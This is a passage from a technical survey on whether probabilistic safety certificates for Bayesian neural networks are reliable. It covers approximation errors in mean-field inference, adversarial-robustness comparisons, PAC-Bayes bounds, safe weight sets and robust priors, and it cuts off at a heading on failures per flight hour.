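These results offer another explanation for the cold posterior effect that doesn't require a poor prior or a poor likelihood. In the linear model, cooling multiplies every mean-field variance by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged. Setting $T=0.505$ with two weights, or $T=0.011$ with 1,024, makes the mean-field prediction along the data direction match the exact one.

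The same temperature makes the certificate worse in the orthogonal direction. With 1,024 weights, the certificate there was almost correct before cooling. After cooling, the standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere, so the certificate is 0.999 for unfamiliar inputs as well, which is dangerously wrong because the exact value is still 0.62.

Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on real data. They fitted several UCI regression tasks with a weighted sum of 500 fixed bump-shaped functions, a model that is linear in its weights. They then searched for the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance. The best temperature was below 1 for training inputs and similar test inputs. It was always higher for test inputs from a held-out range of one variable, and often above 1. Tuning the temperature on a validation set of familiar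 inputs would therefore tend to make the certificates for unfamiliar inputs too high.

### Evidence from networks

The theory covers models that are linear in their weights. For neural networks, Odgers and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence. They used the mean-field method IVON to train two networks of depth 2, one with width 16 and the other with width 512, on points from a sine curve. Both networks' average predictions fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much wider uncertainty bands where the data lay. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment compares the two networks with each other instead of with an exact posterior. A wider network can also have a different prior over functions, which could explain part of the difference.

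A stronger result for a narrower class of networks comes from Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. They prove that as the hidden layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the data. The proof assumes a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation function, meaning one with $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, such as tanh. (A bias on the output can still shift all the predictions by a constant.)

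The proof first limits how far $q$ can move from the prior. The prior is itself one of the candidates for $q$, so the best candidate must do at least as well as the prior on the variational objective. Moving away from the prior therefore only pays for itself up to the resulting improvement in fit, and the possible improvement does not grow with the width. This puts a fixed limit on $\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]$. For a network with one hidden layer of $M$ neurons and $D$ inputs, Coker and colleagues then show that the average prediction can differ from that of the prior by at most

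$$\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\lVert x\rVert^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big].$$

For a typical input with $\lVert x\rVert^2=D$, changing the average prediction from 0 to 1 requires a divergence from the prior of at least 34 nats with 1,000 neurons and 106 nats with 10,000. As the number of neurons grows, the required divergence eventually exceeds any possible gain from a better fit.

Coker and colleagues say their bounds are too loose for commonly used widths, but in experiments the effect appeared at widths well below those at which the bounds guarantee it. With two training points at $-1$ and $+1$, the average prediction of networks wider than 1,000 neurons stayed within about 0.01 of zero. On the concrete dataset, one of the tasks that Wicker and colleagues certified, test error grew with the width of tanh networks.

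The theorem does not extend to ReLU, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which a very wide ReLU network learns. But the fit got worse with width on every dataset they tried, whether or not the predictions were returning to the prior.

In the linear model the mean was always correct, so the error on familiar inputs was mostly conservative. In these wide networks the mean is wrong too, so the error may not be conservative. Suppose the training data show clearly that the output at some input is about 3, the safety limit is 2.5, and the prior gives the output a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An approximation that has returned to the prior gives a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of $\Phi(2.5)=0.994$ at that input, although the data show that it is unsafe. Such a network would fit the training data badly, so an ordinary accuracy check would expose the problem.

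### Overconfidence between clusters of data

An accuracy check would help less with the gaps between observations. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied the usual approximations for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that in some simple cases these approximations cannot represent high uncertainty between two groups of training points, whatever the prior and however good the optimiser.

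For mean-field Gaussians, the limit applies on certain lines, such as those through the origin. If $r$ lies between $p$ and $q$ on such a line (the letters stand for inputs here) and is closer to the origin than both, then

$$\mathbb V[f(r)]\le\mathbb V[f(p)]+\mathbb V[f(q)],$$

where $\mathbb V$ is the variance of the output. For Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs switched on, the variance is a convex function of the input. Between two points, it can never exceed the larger of the variances at the ends.

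The reason is easiest to see for dropout. The first-layer weights are fixed, so each neuron's activation is a fixed function of the input that is zero up to some boundary and rises linearly beyond it. The output weights vary independently, so the variance of the output is a sum of squared activations, each multiplied by a positive number. Every squared activation curves upwards, so their sum does too, and the variance cannot peak between the clusters. Correlated weights would allow negative terms, which could create such a peak.

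Suppose the output's standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters. By the inequality, the mean-field standard deviation between them is at most 0.141. Suppose also that the exact standard deviation there is 1, that outputs are roughly Gaussian, and that an output is again safe if it exceeds the mean by no more than 0.3. Then the mean-field certificate is at least 0.98, while the exact $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.62. These figures for a nonlinear network match those for the two-weight linear model.

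Errors of this size occur in practice. Foong and colleagues trained networks on two clusters of points and compared mean-field inference and dropout with HMC and with the exact solution for an infinitely wide network. HMC and the exact solution gave almost the same results, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, which matches the later theory of Odgers and colleagues.

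Two hidden layers remove the obstacle in theory, because both approximations can then represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, but the added depth did not help in the experiments. Even when Foong and colleagues started the optimisation from a solution with the right uncertainty, training moved away from it. The failure therefore comes at least partly from the variational objective, and giving $q$ a more flexible architecture does not by itself make the certificate more reliable.

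They also tested using uncertainty to choose where to collect more data. On a 14-dimensional dataset about ship propulsion, each method started with five labelled points and then requested the label of the point with the highest predictive variance, 50 times. For exact inference in the infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, this reduced the test error from 0.12 with randomly chosen points to 0.04. For mean-field inference, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94 because the method never requested points from several clusters near the centre of the data.

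Wicker and colleagues suggest that practitioners could collect more data for manoeuvres with poor certificates. This experiment shows how that procedure can fail if the approximation understates the uncertainty in a gap in the data. The certificate there may look good, and then nobody will collect the data that would correct it.

### Certificates from HMC, variational inference and dropout

Few studies have compared certified values across inference methods. Cardelli and colleagues, in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks with 512 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. For two test images, they let one small feature vary within a box and estimated the probability that a sampled network's output would stay within a given tolerance. They repeated this for many box sizes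 and tolerances to get a robustness profile for each method.

With HMC, the probability fell smoothly as the box grew or the tolerance shrank. With variational inference, it also changed smoothly, though less markedly. With dropout, it jumped almost directly from 1 to 0, so either nearly all the sampled networks passed or nearly all failed. The three methods had similar accuracy. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates model uncertainty on adversarial inputs.

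When the profile is near-deterministic, the choice of threshold hardly matters, since a system that passes at 0.6 will almost always pass at 0.98 too. The certificate is then little more than a test of a single network, much like the certificate of a very cold posterior. A regulator who saw only a value near 1 could not tell whether the data or the approximation had removed the disagreement between networks.

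On all ten digits, 50 images were tested against known attacks. Dropout networks consistently resisted weak attacks, but HMC networks were relatively more robust to strong ones. On traffic signs, HMC networks were the most robust in every test, though sometimes less accurate.

HMC and variational inference used the same priors, so the comparison between them is fair in that important respect. For dropout, by contrast, Cardelli and colleagues chose the rate that gave the highest test accuracy. The sharp jump is far larger than the estimation error, so sampling noise cannot explain it. But the profiles cover only two images, and it is doubtful how closely the HMC samples followed the exact posterior. Cardelli and colleagues simulated only five steps of motion per sample, even for a traffic-sign network with over four million weights, while Izmailov and colleagues simulated far more.

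The larger comparison is the collision-avoidance study by Wicker and colleagues. HMC had the higher average lower bound on decision robustness, but its prior variance was also five times as large, as noted in the first section.

The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.11 for HMC and 0.08 for variational inference, so unless the average lower bounds differ by more than 0.08, the true averages could be in the opposite order. The gap also varied much more for HMC, reaching 0.72 for some inputs, compared with about 0.16 for variational inference. Wicker and colleagues attribute this variation to HMC's greater uncertainty where data are scarce, which fits Foong and colleagues' finding that variational inference loses this uncertainty.

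A cleaner comparison would use the same prior, data and architecture for every method. One could draw the same number of networks from each approximate posterior and run the same verifier on each network with its weights fixed, which would avoid the problems with weight boxes. It would also be useful to report results for inputs near the training data separately from results for inputs in the gaps, since the theory predicts opposite errors in the two places.

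### The claim that Bayesian networks resist attacks

The details of the approximation might matter less if Bayesian averaging itself protected against adversarial perturbations. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) argues that it does, under idealised conditions. The paper proves that the gradient of the loss, which many attacks follow, averages to zero over the posterior in the limit of infinite data. Wicker and colleagues list the conditions as infinite data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training.

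This happens because training inputs typically occupy only a small part of the input space. The data do not determine how a network responds in directions that lead out of this part, so different networks in the posterior have different gradients there, and these cancel in the average. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), stresses that the result holds even when the individual networks are vulnerable.

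This last point limits the theorem's use for certificates. If every network in the posterior fails somewhere in the input set, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, however well their gradients cancel. Decision robustness depends on the averaged prediction, but a zero gradient at one input does not prevent that prediction from changing elsewhere in the set, and a certificate must cover the whole set. The cancellation also occurs in directions that the data do not constrain, so it depends on the prior and on how faithfully the approximation preserves the prior in those directions.

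Both papers reported experiments in which Bayesian networks resisted gradient-based attacks. Feng and colleagues re-examined these results, as described earlier. Correcting the evaluation removed the apparent robustness of the HMC networks on MNIST and reduced the accuracy of variational inference under attack from 93.8% to 0.07%. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but conclude that it does not explain how real networks behave.

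They also trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods, including function-space variational inference, which optimises the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. The table shows the results for a four-layer convolutional network, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.1 on FashionMNIST:

| Method | MNIST accuracy, no attack | MNIST accuracy, attacked | FashionMNIST accuracy, attacked | MNIST detection score | FashionMNIST detection score |
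|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 60.2 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| Mean-field variational | 99.2% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| Function-space variational | 99.3% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 8.0% | – | – |

No Bayesian method was significantly more accurate under attack than an ordinary network, even for smaller perturbations. Since attacks give an upper limit on robustness, at most 0.6% of the MNIST test images could receive a valid certificate of a correct decision for these HMC networks at this perturbation size, however good the verifier, so replacing variational inference with HMC would not have helped.

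These results also weaken the interpretation of the collision-avoidance study. Wicker and colleagues presented the higher bounds for HMC as agreeing with two earlier studies, but one of those was the 2020 paper whose experiments did not hold up when re-examined.

The detection scores measure how well a system can use its uncertainty to reject manipulated images. Half of the test images were adversarial. The system rejects the most uncertain images first, and the score is its average accuracy on the images it keeps as it rejects more. Rejecting images at random scores about 50, and the worst possible score is 12.5. Feng and colleagues count all four methods as failures, which is fair for any practical purpose, but HMC scored well above the approximations on both datasets and better than chance on MNIST.

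The choice of inference method may therefore matter more for certificates about uncertainty than for certificates of a correct decision. For example, a developer might want to prove that a network never gives a confident answer on inputs close to a meaningless image. Variational inference and dropout could give quite different bounds from HMC here, even when all three have the same test accuracy.

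## Guarantees that do not need a correct prior

It is hard to show that a neural network's prior is sound, so guarantees that hold without a correct prior are valuable. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average loss on new data, whatever the prior. Safe weight sets confine a controller to weights that a verifier has proved safe, so the prior mass on those weights no longer matters. Robust Bayesian analysis still computes posterior mass, but reports the lowest value over a set of priors.

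### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let $\hat L(w)$ be the average loss of the network with weights $w$ on $N$ examples, and $L(w)$ its expected loss on a new example from the same source. Each loss lies between 0 and 1. For a classifier, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, use the kl form of the bound, which is tighter than the alternatives when nothing else is known about the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ independent examples, every distribution $q$ over weights satisfies

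$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb E_q[\hat L(w)]\,\big\|\,\mathbb E_q[L(w)]\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $p$ is the prior and kl is the binary divergence from the previous section. The largest value of $\mathbb E_q[L(w)]$ that satisfies the inequality is the bound on the expected loss. The standard proof has three steps:

1. Fix a network before seeing the data. Its loss on the examples is then an average of $N$ independent outcomes, and the expected value of $e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\|L(w))}$ is at most $2\sqrt N$.
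2. If $p$ does not depend on the examples, the same limit holds for the average over networks drawn from $p$. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds $2\sqrt N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$.
3. For any function $g$, $\mathbb E_q[g]\le\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\ln\mathbb E_p[e^g]$. Setting $g=N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\|L(w))$ carries the result from $p$ to $q$, and the convexity of kl completes the proof.

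None of these steps requires $p$ to be a plausible belief. The prior only has to be chosen without using the $N$ examples, because otherwise step 2 fails.

Suppose networks drawn from $q$ make errors on 2% of 50,000 examples on average, and the bound should hold with 95% confidence:

| KL term (nats) | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 4.7% |
| 5,000 | 15% |
| 50,000 | 67% |

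McAllester's older form of the bound, quoted in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), puts the KL term under a square root and adds the result to the observed error. For a KL term of 500 nats, it gives about 9.2%, roughly twice the kl bound.

A bad prior affects the bound only through the KL term. Suppose $q$ has 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1 or $-1$. The best zero-mean Gaussian prior has variance 1.25, which gives a KL term of 805 nats and a bound of 5.6%. A variance of 10 gives 1,407 nats and 7.3%, and a variance of 0.1 gives 5,292 nats and 15.7%. The bound at variance 0.1 is the weakest of the three but still valid, whereas the same prior variance in the one-weight model gave a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of nearly 1 for a limit that the true weight could well exceed.

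A developer who computes the bound for several priors and reports the lowest has to divide $\delta$ by the number of priors tried. For 100 priors this adds $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats, so trying many prior variances loosens the bound only slightly, as long as the developer lists them in advance.

The distribution $q$ does not have to come from Bayes' rule, so it can be a mean-field approximation or a cold posterior. The bound therefore applies to the networks the operator deploys, but like the transfer bound in the previous section, it gives no information about a finite set of HMC samples.

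The bound also assumes that the system draws a new network for each decision. If the system takes a majority vote instead, then whenever the vote is wrong, networks with at least half of the posterior mass are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice that of random draws. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) note in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that it can be about twice as high in some situations.

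### Average loss and the worst input

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss on new data from the same source as the sample, not the loss on the worst input in a region. If 1% of encounters involve a strong left turn, a collision-avoidance system could get all of them wrong and still have an error rate below 4.7%. An adversary who chooses the inputs also breaks the assumption that new data come from the same source.

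A different loss can bring the two kinds of guarantee closer together. It is 0 if a verifier proves that the sampled network is safe on a whole box around an encounter, and 1 otherwise. The expected loss is one minus the provable $P_{\text{safe}}$, averaged over new encounters. If the loss averages 2% on 50,000 recorded encounters and the KL term is 500 nats, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ averages at least 95.3% over new encounters, with 95% confidence. This supports the frequency reading of a certificate from the first section, provided the system draws a new network each time. The developer would have to verify many sampled networks on 50,000 boxes and allow for the sampling error. The result would still be an average over encounters, so some boxes could have a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of zero.

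### Learned priors, held-out tests and conformal prediction

A data-dependent prior can make the KL term much smaller. The developer splits the data, trains a prior on one part and computes the bound on the other. Suppose that training the prior on half of the 50,000 examples reduces the KL term from 5,000 to 50 nats. If the error rate on the remaining 25,000 is 2%, the bound falls from 15% to 3.1%.

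If the developer deploys the learned prior unchanged, the KL term is zero and the bound becomes an ordinary test on held-out data. For a network or distribution fixed in advance, a slightly sharper inequality applies, with $\ln(1/\delta)/N$ on the right-hand side. An error rate of 2% on 10,000 held-out examples then gives a bound of 2.4% with 95% confidence. This bound is much tighter than the 4.7% above, needs no prior, and also applies to an averaged prediction. When data are plentiful, it is hard to find a better guarantee of average performance than a held-out test. PAC-Bayes is more useful when data are scarce, because the same examples can be used for both training and certification.

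Conformal prediction, which also needs no correct prior, turns a network's output into a set of possible answers. The developer scores each of $n$ new calibration examples by how badly the network's output fits the correct answer. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest calibration score. With 999 examples and $\alpha=0.02$, this is the 980th smallest.

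If the new example comes from the same source, the set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A poor prior usually makes the sets larger without making the guarantee false. But this guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, and a pilot given a set that contains both "strong left" and "weak left" still does not know which to follow.

### Bayes' rule and temperature in PAC-Bayes

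Germain and colleagues found a close link between these bounds and Bayesian inference. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p(y\mid x,w)$, minimising one common PAC-Bayes bound means minimising

$$N\,\mathbb E_q[\hat L(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

This is the objective of variational inference from the first section. If $q$ can be any distribution, the minimiser is the exact Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is $-\ln p(\mathcal D)$. Bayes' rule therefore has a justification that does not require a correct prior, because it gives the distribution with the best guarantee of this form.

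The result requires the loss to stay within known limits, and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes that log-likelihoods are rarely bounded. A classifier can meet this condition by never giving any class a probability below 1%, which limits the loss to 4.6 nats. But the bound can still be loose. With an average training loss of 0.1, the formula of Germain and colleagues gives 0.44, even with unlimited data.

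Replacing the factor $N$ in the objective with an adjustable number $\lambda$ makes the minimiser a tempered posterior with temperature $T=N/\lambda$. Germain and colleagues show that, in another common bound, $\lambda=N$ leaves a term of $\frac12(b-a)^2$ that does not shrink as $N$ grows, where $a$ and $b$ are the limits of the loss. For the classifier above, this term is 10.6, although the loss cannot exceed 4.6. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt N$ makes the bound converge to the true loss, but with 50,000 examples this gives $T\approx224$. This is far warmer than the ordinary posterior at $T=1$, whereas practitioners usually use temperatures below 1.

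*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* nevertheless reports that a PAC-Bayes reading of $\lambda$ captures the cold posterior effect when $q$ is a simple Laplace approximation with equal variances. The best temperature seems to depend on the bound and on how $q$ is restricted. In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) found that, with Laplace approximations, the coldest temperature often gave the best test accuracy. When a warmer temperature improved calibration, it reduced accuracy. They argue that a temperature is needed because practitioners judge Bayesian models by frequentist measures, such as performance on test data. They conclude from a PAC-Bayes analysis that temperature does not simply correct a misspecified prior or likelihood.

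This conclusion weakens the argument that a cooled posterior must be closer to the right belief. But a PAC-Bayes bound, unlike a $P_{\text{safe}}$ certificate, penalizes cooling. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 increases the KL term by about $\frac12\ln10\approx1.15$ nats for each weight that the data determine well, or 1,150 nats for 1,000 such weights. Cooling tightens the bound only if the training loss falls enough to compensate. Since the kl bound holds for every $q$ at once, the developer can also choose the temperature that gives the lowest bound without adjusting $\delta$.

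### Certificates for controllers

In control, one example is usually a whole run of the system under one random sequence of disturbances. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, prove a bound for a single controller drawn from $q$, because engineers normally install just one. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the data and the draw,

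$$L(w)\ \le\ \hat L(w)+\frac1\lambda\left(\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)+\frac{\lambda C^2}{8N}.$$

Their controllers also keep the system stable for every setting of the weights, so stability does not depend on the prior or on $q$, though it does require knowing the system's dynamics.

On a simple system with a two-parameter controller, the costs of the sampled controllers stayed below the bounds under both a vague prior and one that contained approximate knowledge of the average disturbance. The informative prior gave the tighter bound, as the theory predicts.

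In a harder test, two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or the walls. The controllers had about 900 parameters, and the data consisted of 32 random starting conditions. On 500 new runs, controllers trained in the ordinary way had collision rates of 5.3% and 4.6% for two network types, though the first figure varied widely between random seeds. The PAC-Bayes controllers had rates between 0.65% and 0.91%.

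The certificates guaranteed much less than this performance. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the bound on the cost was above 1 for up to 128 training runs, which is uninformative because Boroujeni and colleagues had rescaled the cost so that it could not exceed 1. A data-dependent prior brought the bound below 1 with as few as four runs. But with 32 runs and 90% confidence, the terms that do not involve the prior add at least 0.19 to the lowest achievable training cost, which makes the bound more than twice the measured test cost. The bound also applies to an average cost that includes penalties for near misses, not to the collision rate. Boroujeni and colleagues tuned the variance of the Gaussian prior by an automated search, and the guarantee holds only if this search did not use the runs that enter the bound.

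Tasdighi and colleagues certified actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their future reward. They trained agents to move five simulated robots, froze each agent, and recorded 100 episodes. They used these episodes to train a small Bayesian network to predict the agent's future reward from its current state, and bounded the prediction error with 97.5% confidence. They kept another 100 episodes for testing.

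They tightened the bound by splitting the data into up to six parts and using the distribution learned from each part as the prior for the next. At each step they bounded only the difference between the new loss and a fraction of the previous one, which tends to vary less than the loss. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, such a recursive scheme implicitly uses a cold posterior at every step except the last, with a temperature that depends on how the data are split. Six parts generally gave the tightest bounds, which on a simulated humanoid needed about half as much data as the non-recursive bounds. For well-trained agents, the correlation between the recursive bounds and the test errors exceeded 0.9 in almost all environments.

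These certificates bound the error in predicting the reward, although Tasdighi and colleagues present them as certificates of the risk of malfunction. An agent that fell over immediately in every episode could receive an excellent certificate, because its reward would be easy to predict. The examples are also not independent, because they come from successive moments of the same episodes. Keeping only some of the moments reduces this dependence but may not remove it.

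Control engineers often use a quadratic cost, which has no upper limit. Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, proves a bound for such costs when the system is linear and the disturbances are Gaussian. Because the cost is a convex quadratic function of the chosen parameters, the certificate also carries over to the mean of $q$, with a correction for estimation error. The engineer can therefore install one fixed controller. Herceg tested this on a double integrator, which models an object whose acceleration the controller sets, with 110 free parameters:

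| Training runs | Cost on new runs | Certificate | Certificate if the disturbance covariance were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.22 | 97.51 | 10.52 |
| 40 | 3.24 | 22.57 | 6.73 |
| 100 | 3.23 | 11.19 | 5.52 |
| 400 | 3.18 | 5.68 | 4.36 |

With ten runs, the certificate was 30 times the measured cost, mostly because of uncertainty about the disturbances, but the controller was already good. Ordinary least-cost training on ten runs gave an average cost of 164, and adding a penalty on large parameters reduced this to 4.96. Minimising the bound can therefore be a good training method even when the certificate is too loose to use.

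Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems*, assume that each system is drawn at random from some distribution, such as machines from the same production line, and that the engineer knows limits on its parameters and on the noise, but not the parameters themselves. They report control costs comparable to those of an optimal controller that uses the true parameters. However, their theorem restricts $\lambda$ to a range that does not grow with the number of runs, so the KL penalty in the stated bound does not shrink as data accumulate. The proof appears to allow a wider range, which would fix this.

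All of these bounds assume that deployment resembles training. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing the distribution of disturbances to shift by a Wasserstein distance of up to $r$. If the cost under controller $w$ changes by at most $K(w)$ per unit change in the disturbance, then the expected cost rises by at most $r\,K(w)$. Adding the average of this penalty to the ordinary bound gives a guarantee for every distribution within that distance.

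They tested the method on a double integrator with $r=0.08$, about 85% of the typical length of a disturbance vector in training. After they shifted the mean disturbance, the test cost exceeded the ordinary bound at every training set size, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower cost under the shift. But they chose a shift within the radius $r$. In practice, an engineer cannot learn from training data how far the deployment environment will differ, and so has to justify $r$ on other grounds, much as one has to justify a prior.

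### Safe weight sets

A controller acts repeatedly, so even a high probability of safety at each step may not be enough. If it drew a new network at each of 100 steps, and each network independently had a 98% chance of being safe, all 100 would be safe only 13% of the time. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) argue that even a 99.9% guarantee is insufficient for millions of vehicles. A Gaussian posterior also gives some probability to every region of weight space, so it usually includes some unsafe networks.

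Their solution is to truncate the posterior. They take a box in which each weight lies within $\epsilon$ of its posterior mean, prove that every network in the box is safe, and reject any sampled network outside it. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore 1 under the truncated posterior, and the proof does not depend on how much mass the box had under the original posterior.

For a single decision, the proof shows that no combination of an input in the given set and weights in the box can produce an unsafe output. Lechner and colleagues write this as a system of constraints and give it to a solver. Unlike interval propagation, the constraints account for the inputs that neurons share, but solving them can take exponential time in the worst case.

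To cover an unlimited time, they look for a set of system states with three properties:

- It contains every possible initial state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, a controller with any weights in the box leads to another state in the set.

A system that starts in such a set, known as a safe positive invariant, can never leave it. A second neural network learns to classify states as inside or outside, and a solver checks the three properties. If the solver finds a counterexample, the second network trains on it and the solver checks again, until no counterexample remains.

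Suppose a system has one state $x$ and follows $x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-w\,x_t$, and safety means that $x$ stays between $-1$ and 1. For any $w$ from 0.2 to 2.2, the factor $1.2-w$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so a state that starts in the safe range stays there forever, even if the controller draws a new $w$ at every step. If the posterior mean is 0.7, the engineer can take $\epsilon=0.5$ and accept every $w$ between 0.2 and 1.2. The guarantee is the same whether this range held 68% or 1% of the original posterior probability.

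The prior still influences where the box lies, how well the controller performs, and how many draws fall outside the box and must be rejected. If the weights are independent, drawing each one directly from a truncated Gaussian avoids these rejections.

This method is legitimate because the weights belong to a controller, which an engineer is free to choose. It would be circular if the weights represented an unknown environment, because the real environment could still be one of the dangerous possibilities that were discarded from the model.

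The proof also requires a correct model of the environment. If the true factor in the example were 1.5 instead of 1.2, a controller with $w=0.2$ would multiply the state by 1.3 at every step, and the state would soon leave the safe range. Lechner and colleagues assume that the next state is a known function of the current state and the action, without random disturbances, and that the controller observes the state exactly. The engineer must also specify the initial and unsafe states correctly.

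Lechner and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning. The agent explores using only weights from the safe set, and after each training step the algorithm moves the mean weights back into the set if they left it. This preserves some of the variety that makes a Bayesian controller useful for exploration, without allowing unsafe actions under the assumed model.

### Sets of priors

When the weights do represent beliefs about the world, the modeller can use a set of priors instead of a single one. Robust Bayesian analysis computes

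$$\underline P_{\text{safe}}=\inf_{p\in\Pi}P_{\text{safe}}(p),$$

the lowest certified probability over all priors in a class $\Pi$. This does not require any particular prior to be correct, only that the class contains an acceptable one.

A credal Bayesian neural network applies this idea with a finite list of priors and sometimes several likelihoods. (A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions.) The modeller computes an approximate posterior for each combination and reports the range of their predictions. A finite list covers more than it may seem to. For a mixture of priors $p_k$ with weights $c_k$,

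$$P_{\text{safe}}=\frac{\sum_k c_k\,p_k(\mathcal D)\,P_{\text{safe}}(p_k)}{\sum_k c_k\,p_k(\mathcal D)},$$

where $p_k(\mathcal D)$ is the probability of the data under prior $k$. This is a weighted average, so it is never below the smallest $P_{\text{safe}}(p_k)$. Verifying five posteriors therefore also covers every mixture of the five priors.

In the one-weight model, with prior variances of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, the lowest $P_{\text{safe}}$ for an output of at most 2.5 is 0.844. This is useful because it shows that the 0.978 under variance 1 depended on the prior. For an output of at least 1.5, the lowest value is 0.0003, which comes from the prior with variance 0.1, and that prior fits the data badly. Without it, the lowest value would be 0.588. The worst case ignores how well each prior fits the data, so a single implausible prior can determine the result.

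A wider class can only lower the result. Suppose the prior variance is 1 but the prior mean may lie anywhere between $-m$ and $m$. The lowest $P_{\text{safe}}$ for an output of at most 2.5 is then:

| $m$ | Lowest $P_{\text{safe}}$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.978 |
| 1 | 0.941 |
| 2 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.007 |

Another classical choice is to keep 99% of the original prior and let the remaining 1% be any distribution. The worst case puts this 1% on the unsafe weight that fits the data best, here just above 2.5. $P_{\text{safe}}$ then falls from 0.978 to 0.916, which is still informative. But suppose the model has 999 further weights, each with a prior and data of the same kind, that do not affect the output in question. The worst case can then put the same 1% on the best-fitting values of these weights too. This multiplies the probability of the data by about 11 for each weight, so the lowest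 $P_{\text{safe}}$ is practically zero.

The same thing happens in real networks, because a large network can usually fit all the training data and still misbehave somewhere between the training points. An unrestricted class of priors contains one that favours such a network. The prior-ratio bound from the third section became useless in high dimensions for a similar reason. A useful class has to exclude such priors, and the modeller has to justify excluding them.

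A bound can be correct even if it is too loose to certify safety. In the example of the two altitude sensors, $P_{\text{safe}}$ when the sensors disagreed ranged from 0.25 to 0.998 depending on the prior variance, however much data came from agreeing sensors. A regulator who saw only the 0.998 would not know that it depended on the prior, whereas one who saw the whole range could require a test with a failed sensor.

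The main drawback is that every prior needs its own inference run, which takes a lot of computation with HMC. With faster methods, each posterior in the set has the approximation errors described in the previous section, and if all of them miss the same peak, the lowest value will also be too high. Worst-case priors are more practical when the unknown is a single number, such as a system's failure rate, because there are then no other weights through which an implausible prior could affect the result.

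## Whether these certificates can support high-stakes deployment

Whether a system is fit for service depends on how often it will fail in operation, how uncertain that estimate is, and how much harm a failure would cause. For civil transport aircraft, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

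Uncertainty about the rate can matter more than the most likely rate. Suppose an assessor is 98% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, but thinks there is a 2% chance that it fails once in ten thousand. The expected rate is

$$0.98\times10^{-9}+0.02\times10^{-4}\approx2\times10^{-6}$$

per hour, which is 2,000 times the requirement. Nearly all of it comes from the 2%. So even if a regulator accepted a certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.98 as a degree of belief, the decision would depend mostly on how bad the remaining 2% could be, and the certificate gives no information about that.

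### From a certified box to failures per flight hour

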